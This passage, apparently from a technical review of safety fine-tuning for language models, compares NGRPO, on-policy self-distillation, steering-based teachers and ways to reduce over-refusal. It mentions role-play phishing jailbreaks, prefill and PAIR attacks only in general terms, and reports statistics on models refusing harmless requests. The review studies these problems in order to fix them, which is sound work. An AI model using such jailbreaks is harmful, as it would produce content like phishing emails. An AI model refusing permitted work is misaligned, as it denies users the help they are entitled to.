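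**Penalising all-unsafe groups.** *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary answer with the maximum reward when computing the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. In an all-unsafe group of eight, every real answer then has an advantage of about −0.35, so training makes all of them less likely.

This gives very little direction. Since the mean gradients over safe and unsafe answers satisfy $\alpha g^{+} + (1-\alpha)g^{-} = 0$, moving against the unsafe answers gives

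$$-g^{-} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,g^{+}.$$

On average, penalizing an unsafe answer to the role-play works like rewarding a safe one, but is only about a hundredth as strong, because most of the probability it takes from one phishing email goes to other phishing emails.

NGRPO also weakens the signal from mixed groups, because the imaginary answer raises the group's mean reward. In an example from Nan and colleagues, one answer in a group of eight is correct, and its advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76. In the one-logit model, the role-play's total expected weight falls from 0.026 under GRPO to 0.022 under NGRPO. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that NGRPO didn't make Qwen3-8B safer than plain GRPO did.

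Penalties seem to work better in mathematics, where moving away from a wrong solution may lead to a right one. NGRPO raised the share of AIME 2025 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved within 256 attempts from 53% to 60%. He et al. use a similar method, which adds imaginary rewards to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Applying it only to the all-wrong groups raised a 1.5B model's accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%.

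Feng and colleagues penalise wrong answers more heavily when the model assigns them higher probability. After normalisation, the least likely wrong answers get a positive advantage. This improved results on hard mathematics problems, but on the role-play it would reward unusual phishing emails, which is similar to the diversification that Chen and colleagues want to prevent.

Strong penalties can also destabilise training. Nan and colleagues show a run with fixed penalties in which the model's performance collapsed. Li and Shi found that agents trained only on penalties stopped completing tasks in every run, since doing nothing avoids all penalties. A chat model might similarly learn to give empty or incoherent answers, which a guard could classify as safe.

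**Adding a reference answer.** Of these remedies, only a supervised loss on a safe answer shows the model what to do when all its own answers are unsafe. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) does this in mathematics, adding a teacher's correct solutions only for prompts where every sampled answer is wrong. Beacon adds references for every harmful prompt, including those that the model already refuses. Adding them only where every sampled answer is unsafe would concentrate the supervised training on prompts where GRPO has no signal, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

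Reference answers are also easier to get in safety training than in mathematics. Solving a hard math problem may require a stronger model, but the model being trained can often write a safe answer if it is instructed to refuse.

A developer could instead run supervised training first, so that fewer groups are all unsafe when reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu's experiments on coding problems suggest keeping that stage short. When they extended supervised training of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 1 to 5.8 epochs, the model's success rate before GRPO rose from 15% to 19%, but the highest share of problems it solved within ten attempts at any point during GRPO fell from 81% to 48%. The longer training had made the model's answers less varied, and its success rate then fell so low during GRPO that most groups contained only wrong answers. Adding a KL penalty or softening the training targets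 didn't fix this. Refusals don't have to be as varied as programs, so the supervised stage may be able to run longer in safety training.

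## Training on token-level targets instead of accepted answers

When all the sampled answers to a prompt are unsafe, training can still use a reference answer, but someone has to obtain it first. On-policy self-distillation works without one. The model in training, the student, answers a harmful prompt as it normally would. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, receives the same prompt preceded by an instruction to refuse. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

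*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced OPSA, a safety version of on-policy self-distillation. For harmless prompts, the teacher receives an instruction to help, so OPSA needs each prompt labeled as harmful or harmless, but it doesn't need a guard to judge the answers during training. The student never receives the instruction, so it has to learn to refuse without it.

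### What replaces the acceptance rate

Let $c$ be the safety instruction, $p_T$ the teacher's distribution and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. In its simplest form, the loss for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The token-level loss doesn't include a guard verdict, so the gradient isn't set to zero when an answer is unsafe. If the sampled answer is treated as fixed when computing the gradient, as is usual in distillation, the negative gradient for each possible next token's logit is the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. A prompt's weight therefore depends on how much the two models' next-token predictions differ over the student's answer.

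Suppose that an answer is a single token, "refuse" or "comply". The student refuses with probability $\alpha$ and the teacher with probability $\tau$. The divergence is

$$\tau\log\frac{\tau}{\alpha}+(1-\tau)\log\frac{1-\tau}{1-\alpha},$$

and the push on the student's logit is $\tau-\alpha$. The next table uses invented teacher probabilities for the three phishing prompts.

| Prompt | Student refuses (α) | Teacher refuses (τ) | Divergence | Push (τ − α) | Share |
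|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 6% |
| Translation | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Role-play | 0.01 | 0.80 | 3.19 | 0.79 | 52% |
| Role-play, if the teacher complies too | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 1% |

The role-play prompt gets about half of the gradient if the teacher refuses it, but only 1% if the teacher complies too, which is less than under the unnormalised loss. With a teacher that always refuses, the push would be $1-\alpha$, the same weight as under the normalised loss. But under the normalised loss, it took about 99 samples of the role-play for the signal to match the noise. Here the first token's gradient has no sampling noise, because the loss compares whole distributions and does not depend on which token the student samples.

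This result depends on the direction of the divergence. The formula above is the forward KL. Some methods use the reverse KL, with the student's distribution first, and the push is then

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ appears again. The term in brackets grows as $\alpha$ falls, but far too slowly to compensate for this factor. With the same teacher, the role-play's share falls from 52% to 6%. OPSA uses an equal mixture of the two directions, which gives the role-play a share of about 33%.

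Fu and colleagues compared the three losses on Qwen3-0.6B. Forward KL left the fewest harmful answers (11.8%), followed by reverse KL (13.6%) and the mixture (15.4%). Based on the formula, we would expect forward KL to leave fewer than reverse KL, as it did, but the mixture should have come between them. Fu and colleagues preferred the mixture because the model trained with it refused fewer harmless prompts.

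### When the student's answer is already harmful

Real answers are longer than one token, so the teacher has to continue from whatever the student has already written. For the role-play prompt, 99 of the student's 100 answers are phishing emails, so most of the teacher's later targets follow harmful text. Even when instructed to refuse, the teacher may continue an email that is already two paragraphs long.

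In *EOPSA*, a follow-up from September, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with the teacher rescue rate, which is how often an answer is safe when the student writes the first part and the teacher finishes it. The rate fell sharply as the student's part got longer, so they limited answers to 128 tokens at first and allowed 1,024 once the rescue rate at that length reached 75%, at step 50. On Qwen3-1.7B, this schedule gave 86.1% safe answers, compared with 82.8% when they allowed 1,024 tokens from the start. The limit applies to all prompts at once, though, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's reliability may vary a lot between samples.

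Much of the decision to refuse or comply happens at the start of the answer, so the one-token example is less artificial than it looks. Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between the instructed teacher and the untrained student on 500 harmful prompts. It was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also high on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here".

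Some of the divergence is unrelated to safety. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but over half of the divergence in that group came from punctuation, function words, changes of topic vocabulary and differences in confidence about the same word. They then compared three ways of choosing 2% of tokens to train on. Random tokens gave 80.4% safe answers, the tokens with the largest divergence gave 85.3%, and tokens where the teacher turned toward refusal or a discussion of risk gave 90.0%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a similar problem in reasoning, where formatting can account for most of the gradient if every token is weighted equally.

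A prompt can therefore get a large weight because the instruction changes the teacher's style. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the teacher received a written list of safety principles and its answers became short and formulaic. The student learned this style too, and its helpfulness win rate against the starting model fell to 25%, where 50% would be a tie.

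### Choosing the instruction by teacher flip rate

The choice of instruction matters a great deal because a teacher that complies with a harmful prompt gives no useful signal. Fu and colleagues choose the instruction by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. The model generates both answers at temperature zero, and computing the rate requires no training.

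They had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions that varied in strictness, length, framing, level of detail and refusal style, and scored them on HarmBench. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, chosen for their low, medium and high flip rates. Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the share of harmful answers on HarmBench after training.

| Instruction | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B |
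|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, one sentence | 11%, 73% | 19%, 42% | 9%, 76% |
| Firm | 71%, 11% | 58%, 16% | 35%, 40% |
| Strict, with a list of forbidden workarounds | 78%, 5% | 66%, 9% | 54%, 35% |

Flip rates range from 9% to 78%, and higher rates go with fewer harmful answers in every model. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of −1.00 within each model, but each correlation rests on only three instructions, and nobody trained on the other 27. Three points would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The three models are not independent tests either, because the instructions rank in the same order each time. The result is good evidence that the one-sentence instruction is a poor choice, but weak evidence that flip rate could be used to pick the best of several strict instructions.

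Fu and colleagues also used HarmBench both to choose the instruction and to test the result. Their appendix shows that over-refusal rose with flip rate, although they write that it did not. Refusals of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak rose from 0.3% under the mild instruction to 23.5% under the strict one on Qwen3-0.6B, from zero to 19.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 4.1% to 16.5% on the DeepSeek model.

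The flip rate is also easy to misread because it can't exceed the share of prompts that the model answers harmfully to begin with. Subtracting the flip rate from that share gives a rough estimate of how often the teacher still complies. With the strict instruction, this is about 6% of HarmBench prompts for Qwen3-0.6B and 34% for the DeepSeek model. For Qwen3-1.7B the difference is slightly negative, presumably because the two measurements used different samples, so the true figure is probably near zero. After full OPSA training with that instruction, the harmful rates were 4.4% for Qwen3-0.6B, 25.0% for the DeepSeek model and 0.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. This is roughly what we would expect if students mostly fail where their teachers fail, though three models are too few to establish this.

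### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe

The main experiment compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' supervised method. Both methods used the same 40,000 SafeChain prompts, made three passes through their training data, and updated all of the model's parameters. In the table, the figure for harmful answers is an average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the figure for reasoning is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

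| Model | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, OPSA | Reasoning, untrained | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 51.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
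| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

On average, OPSA's rate of harmful answers was 4.7 points lower than ThinkSafe's, and its reasoning score was 3.0 points higher. It was safer on four of the five models and better at reasoning on all five. Each result comes from one training seed, and Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the safety test sets, which makes both methods look better than they are.

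OPSA generates more answers during training than ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe generates its answers once and reuses them, whereas an OPSA student generates new ones on every pass, about 120,000 in all, and the teacher must process each one. Fu and colleagues used two A100 GPUs for the small models and four for the 8B models, but don't report training times.

Liu and colleagues reran both methods on three models, two of which were not in the original comparison. OPSA again gave more safe answers than ThinkSafe, by 9.3 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 3.6 on Qwen3-4B and 23.0 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also beat GRPO on all three. However, OPSA refused more harmless prompts than ThinkSafe in every rerun. In the original experiments, it had refused fewer on four of the five models.

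Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the student's own current answers. The comparison with ThinkSafe can't show this by itself, because OPSA also learns from whole distributions rather than single tokens and keeps every prompt, while ThinkSafe's guard filters its data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) better isolates this factor by using one separately trained safe teacher and changing only whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers. Student-written answers worked better, but the test used only one pair of 1.7B models.

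The attack results fit the finding about early tokens. When an attacker forced the model to begin with a compliant phrase, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on all five models, and the attack never succeeded on two of them. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five. Those rewritten requests are probably the closest thing in these experiments to the role-play.

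### SafeSteer limits where the teacher acts

A teacher given only a safety instruction may still comply with a hard prompt. To make this rarer, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, June 2026) compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds that direction to the teacher's activations at every token. Across seven safety tests, the steered teachers gave harmful answers at most 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.7% to 4.5% for teachers with only the instruction.

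The steered teacher refuses nearly everything else too, including a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Li and colleagues therefore let it influence only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They generate refusals with the steered teacher and select the tokens whose probability the steering raises most consistently. Training then needs only 100 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each, and no harmless data.

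| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

All four models were already fairly safe, so these results provide little evidence about a model that has lost most of its refusals. The Llama models improved much less, perhaps because their learning rate was a tenth of Qwen's. Restricting the loss to part of the vocabulary seems to protect other abilities. When Li and colleagues applied it to the whole vocabulary, average scores on mathematics and coding fell by 0.4 to 3.9 points.

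SafeSteer's loss is less promising for hard prompts than its teacher. The loss uses reverse KL, which shrinks the gradient toward refusal when the student rarely refuses. It also averages over the length of each answer, so if the student and teacher disagree only in the first 10 tokens, a 500-token phishing email dilutes that disagreement ten times as much as a 50-token refusal does.

If "refuse" is the only safety token counted in the one-token example, the loss becomes $\alpha\log(\alpha/\tau)$, which is lowest at $\alpha=\tau/e$, about 37% of the teacher's refusal probability. Taken literally, this formula would make the student refuse the blunt request less often. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one would avoid this. When Li and colleagues tried it, harmful answers fell further on three of the four models, but general ability dropped by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

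### Does a large divergence mark a useful prompt?

Giving a prompt a large weight helps only if the student can learn something from it. The closest test of this in safety training is *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar quantity to select prompts. It samples one answer from the student and one from a teacher that is given a safety policy, then keeps the prompts for which the student assigns a much higher probability to its own answer than to the teacher's. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the selected prompts produced 88% safe answers on WildJailbreak, compared with 74% for the same number of randomly chosen prompts. Compliance on XSTest was about the same.

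That is a large gain, but it comes from one model. The prompts were also synthetic and uneven in quality, so part of the gain may come from removing bad ones. The rule also tends to drop any prompt on which teacher and student both comply. It may concentrate training on hard prompts the teacher can handle while removing the ones it can't.

Research on reasoning suggests the opposite. *PACED* (2026) finds that in distillation, problems with success rates near zero produce large gradients that point in nearly random directions from one problem to the next, so it gives these problems less weight. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) weights problems by $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the success rate. This is the same weight that GRPO gives problems when groups are large. Refusals are more alike than mathematics solutions, so gradients from different jailbreaks may point in more similar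 directions, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Neither Fu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report results by prompt difficulty, so the claim that token-level targets even out the signal is an inference from the loss. Benchmark averages can't replace that measurement. Untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 83% of HarmBench prompts and 53% of WildJailbreak prompts, so HarmBench's plain requests were the harder ones for that model. OPSA's smaller average advantage over ThinkSafe on WildJailbreak (3.2 points, compared with 5.9 on HarmBench) therefore doesn't show that OPSA struggles with hard prompts.

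A direct test would estimate the student's and the instructed teacher's acceptance rates on each prompt before training. If the one-token model is right, prompts with a low student rate and a high teacher rate should improve most, and prompts where both rates are low should hardly improve unless they benefit from training on the others. For prompts where both rates are low, a developer could use a stronger instruction or a steered teacher, or replace the teacher with the improved student partway through training. When Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher every 100 steps on Qwen3-1.7B, safe answers rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

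## Limiting refusals of harmless requests

Several methods that made models safer on hard prompts also made them refuse more harmless requests. For example, a model trained on Escalate's refusals refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The harmful examples seem to cause this, rather than fine-tuning itself. Gupta and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the hardest harmful prompts raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks by about 60 points, while training it on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised the rate by 8 to 10 points.

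### How refusals spread to similar prompts

All prompts share the model's parameters, so a training step on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a formula for this effect on the first token of an answer. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with target $y$, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens for another prompt $x'$ change by roughly

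$$-\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for $x$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The middle term, $K$, measures how much a change at $x$ carries over to $x'$. Earlier sections defined the overlap between two prompts for a single refusal logit, and $K$ extends it to the whole vocabulary.

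Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a con artist charms a hotel clerk. This harmless request might have an overlap of 0.3 with the harmful role-play and none with the blunt request or the translation request. In the one-logit model, training on the role-play pushes the novelist's request toward refusal with a force of 0.003 under the unnormalised loss and 0.30 under the normalised loss. Part of this difference comes from the normalised loss's larger total weight, but if we scale both updates to the same total, the push is still about 17 times as strong under the normalised loss. Some overlap is necessary, though, because it lets the model refuse harmful role-plays that it has never seen.

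Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused a growing share of both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. By the end, all three refused over 20% of these harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing temporarily reached about 10% even on ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

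They then estimated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. $K$ was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and training barely changed it. This fits the explanation, but the measurement has two weaknesses. The harmful prompts and look-alikes both came from XSTest, where their vocabulary is matched by design, while the ordinary prompts came from another dataset. The reported values also omit the sign of $K$, so they show that the two kinds of prompt strongly affect each other, but not that the effect is toward refusal.

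A better test is to reduce the overlap and see whether false refusals fall. Before the safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage of contrastive learning, which pushes apart the model's internal activations for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. The measured $K$ between the two groups fell. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless look-alikes in OR-Bench that the model answered rose from 34% to 71%, while safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. Adding the same look-alike prompts to ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of look-alikes answered to only 53%. The extra stage did make answers worse in general, and the two larger models won only about 46% of answer-quality comparisons against the models without it.

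### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

Gradient overlap doesn't identify which parts of a prompt the model has learned to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, look for these parts in the training prompts. Harmful requests usually contain harmless material too. For example, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" opens politely and asks for help making a video. A model trained to refuse the whole request may also associate refusal with these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

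GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training prompt and kept everything else. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about how to get documents out of a cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version at three levels, with level 3 the furthest from the original. The table shows how often an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused these prompts.

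| Harmless prompt | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Refusals at 20% of the loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2, one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3, several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about triggers, since a model that refuses 96% of even the loosest rewrites may be refusing almost everything. In the last column, which is more informative, false refusals fall as the wording moves away from the training prompts, although part of the drop may occur because vaguer requests sound less risky. In a separate test on Llama 2, the model's internal activations were closer to those for the triggers on ordinary user questions it refused than on those it answered. This is a correlation, but it is a different kind of evidence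 that agrees with the kernel measurements.

### Giving harmful examples less weight

If harmful examples cause the false refusals, an obvious remedy is to reduce their weight. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless look-alikes. They multiplied the loss on the harmful prompts by 0.75 or 0.5 and left the loss on the others unchanged. In the table below, STL is a collection of 516 harmful requests, and the last column averages results on five sets of look-alikes, including XSTest. The bottom row shows results for their alternative, described below.

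| Training | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Safe answers, STL | XSTest answered | All look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 96% | 97.9% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| Weight 0.75 | 91% | 93.6% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
| Weight 0.5 | 86% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 87.5% |
| Gradient projection | 95% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 87.4% |

Halving the weight lowered the safety score on JailbreakBench from 0.96 to 0.86. This difference is only ten prompts, but the score dropped by a similar amount on the larger STL collection. The share of look-alikes the model answered rose by 2 points on average, but it did not rise on XSTest.

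The overlap between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes could explain the poor exchange. A smaller weight weakens the push toward refusal by the same factor for both, so it moves the model along the trade-off without improving it. The starting model probably matters as well. Llama-2-7B-Chat had already had safety training and answered only 26% of the hardest look-alikes before this experiment. Most of its false refusals therefore came from earlier training, and a lower weight in the new training could do little to reduce them.

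Nobody seems to have tested whether lowering the weight on only the easy harmful prompts would reduce safety less than lowering it on all harmful prompts. The one-logit model suggests it would, since the language model already refuses the easy ones.

### Removing the overlapping gradient directions

Chen and colleagues' alternative leaves the harmful examples at full weight and changes the gradients of the look-alikes. They first compute the gradient of each harmful training example and use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the ten directions that account for most of the gradients' squared length. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are these ten directions, the gradient $g$ of each look-alike example becomes

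$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and a single refusal direction, which lies along the first. Removing the component along that direction would change the gradient from a harmless look-alike request from (3, 4) to (0, 4). The model still learns to answer the look-alike, but only through changes outside the refusal directions.

Ten directions are enough because refusals resemble each other. On new harmful prompts, the ten directions captured 82–89% of the squared length of the average gradient. Those prompts were general harmful requests, so jailbreaks as varied as the role-play might need more.

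It isn't obvious that the projection should reduce false refusals. The harmful gradients still push look-alikes toward refusal, and if the removed component was countering that push, the projection discards part of the correction. Chen and colleagues prove that the projection helps if, within the ten directions, the inner product of the gradients for refusing and for answering a look-alike exceeds the squared length of the gradient for answering. They also tested the broader claim that harmful gradients raise the chance of refusing look-alikes. A sufficient condition for this held for 70–84% of look-alike prompts. But the predicted and actual changes had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37, so the calculation is a weak guide to which harmless prompts will become more likely to be refused.

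The results are better than the theory. The projection alone got the model to answer about as many look-alikes as halving the harmful weight did, with almost no loss of safety. Combining it with contrastive learning raised the model's answer rate on OR-Bench's hardest look-alikes from 66% to 77%, and the full method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning held across five seeds. The gain was small on Qwen3-8B, which already answered most look-alikes, rising from 96.9% to 98.7% on XSTest. Extracting the directions added about two minutes to a nine-and-a-half-minute training run.

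In a control run, projecting out ten random directions unexpectedly lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered from 89.8% to 84.9%. The model had over a million trainable parameters, so ten random directions should contain almost none of any gradient, and this run should have matched ordinary fine-tuning. The drop is larger than the variation between seeds, which suggests the control runs differed in some other way. This weakens the evidence that the choice of directions explains the gain.

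### Choosing harmless training data

A developer can also keep a model from refusing harmless requests by adding terms to the objective that apply only to those requests, as Beacon does, or by training on additional harmless examples. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of additional harmless examples at OpenAI. The 6,700 safety-training conversations included borderline requests that the model should answer, such as a request to classify a harmful text. More recent experiments compare different kinds of harmless data.

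López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless SafeChain prompts to their refusal data for Qwen3-8B and varied who wrote the answers. In one version another model wrote them, and in the other Qwen wrote them and a guard confirmed that they weren't refusals. After four epochs, using Qwen's own answers cut refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 15.20% to 5.20%, and the drop was larger when the refusal data included grafted refusals. In both versions, the loss on harmless examples keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model. Self-written answers presumably work better because they apply this constraint to the kind of answer the model gives in practice. However, the guard checked only the self-written answers, so the filtering may explain part of the difference.

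Harmless data can also undo much of the safety gain. After 12 epochs, averaged over two seeds, the model trained with self-written harmless answers refused 3% of safe XSTest prompts but gave unsafe answers to 20.6% of general harmful prompts, compared with 26.3% before training. Training on Escalate's refusals alone almost eliminated unsafe answers but caused the high rate of false refusals mentioned above. All the harmful training prompts were political, so most of the safety gain on general harmful prompts may have come from a tendency to refuse indiscriminately.

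The next experiment focused on the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. For each harmful political prompt, a generator wrote a harmless request on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for an argument that the Australian Border Force enforced a refugee policy maliciously, and the harmless one is a question about the force's role in that policy. López-Ávila and colleagues added 4,986 of the harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

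| Qwen3-8B, 4 epochs | Harmless partner refused | Harmful partner refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal data only | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With harmless partners | 4.16% | 87.72% |

This amounts to 443 fewer false refusals and 64 fewer correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage answering them does. It would also help to know whether the 64 lost refusals were on hard prompts, but the paper doesn't break them down by difficulty.

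The same kind of data also reduced false refusals of harmless partners on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 82.0% to 28.7%, while correct refusals fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. The benefit did not extend to XSTest prompts, where refusals stayed at 13.2% on Qwen and rose slightly on the DeepSeek model.

Xue and colleagues also found that harmless examples work best when they resemble the harmful ones. They trained the uncensored Llama 3 on refusals along with either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless prompts made from refusal triggers. The model refused 57% of ordinary user questions when trained with the general instructions, but only 21% with the trigger-based prompts. However, the trigger-based prompts made the model less safe, raising harmful answers on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%. Replacing the original triggers with looser rewrites brought refusals of ordinary questions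 back up to 55–60%.

The size of the advantage is doubtful. The model trained with general instructions also refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, which is strange for a model trained on 22,000 examples of answering ordinary requests. Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture and saw nothing so extreme. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, and something in their loss weighting or training may have made the comparison model unusually bad.

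### Testing a balancing method

A fair test trains every method on the same harmful and harmless prompts for the same number of updates, and fixes the stopping point in advance. In several of López-Ávila and colleagues' runs, longer training reduced false refusals but increased harmful answers, so picking the best checkpoint for each method could reverse a ranking.

Before training, the developer should estimate the starting model's acceptance rate on each test prompt, group the prompts by that rate, and use the same groups in every later comparison. Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful test prompts.

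| Initial acceptance rate | Prompts | Harmful answers, before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 700 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 250 | 40% | 4% | 14% |
| Below 0.1 | 50 | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| All harmful prompts | 1,000 | 16.3% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 500 | 3% | 8% | 8% |

Method A has the better average and the same rate of false refusals, but it has barely changed the result for the hardest group. Someone who wants a harmful answer will look for those prompts. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish 90% from 40%, but distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred. Hard prompts are rare in a random sample, so the developer should collect extra ones and report the result for this group separately.

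The test also needs to include whole types of attack that the training data left out, because a developer can't predict from other methods how well a new one will handle them. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tested a defence that adjusts a model's activations. When the defence was trained on a single attack type, the average harmfulness score was 9% on that type but 32% on five others. *AttentionSwitch* reports that narrow training barely weakened a different defence, which blocked 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests and 96.6% after training on three types.

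The paired political data show that one set of harmless prompts isn't enough either. XSTest covers harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts cover jailbreak-like framing, and matched pairs cover the boundary between harmful and harmless requests on the same subject.

The judge that scores the answers should differ from the guard that filtered the training data and preferably come from another model family. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges may favour the outputs of related models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between safety judges' verdicts on individual answers, so a gain under one judge might not appear under another. People should also read a sample from the hardest group, where guard errors matter most.

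Several training seeds are needed to tell a real gain from luck. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs with identical settings had refusal rates 20 points apart, though on a test of ten prompts. *DACE* (2026) trained with three seeds and found that its safety gains far exceeded the variation between runs, but the small differences in answering harmless requests did not. Measuring false-refusal rates may therefore require more seeds than measuring safety.

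Repeating only the safety training can still be misleading. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 small base models the same safety training with two seeds each. Two copies of the same base model failed on nearly the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. For base models that differed only in their pretraining seed, the correlation was 0.811. A developer who wants to recommend a balancing method for other models should therefore repeat the test on several base models and remeasure the acceptance rates for each.
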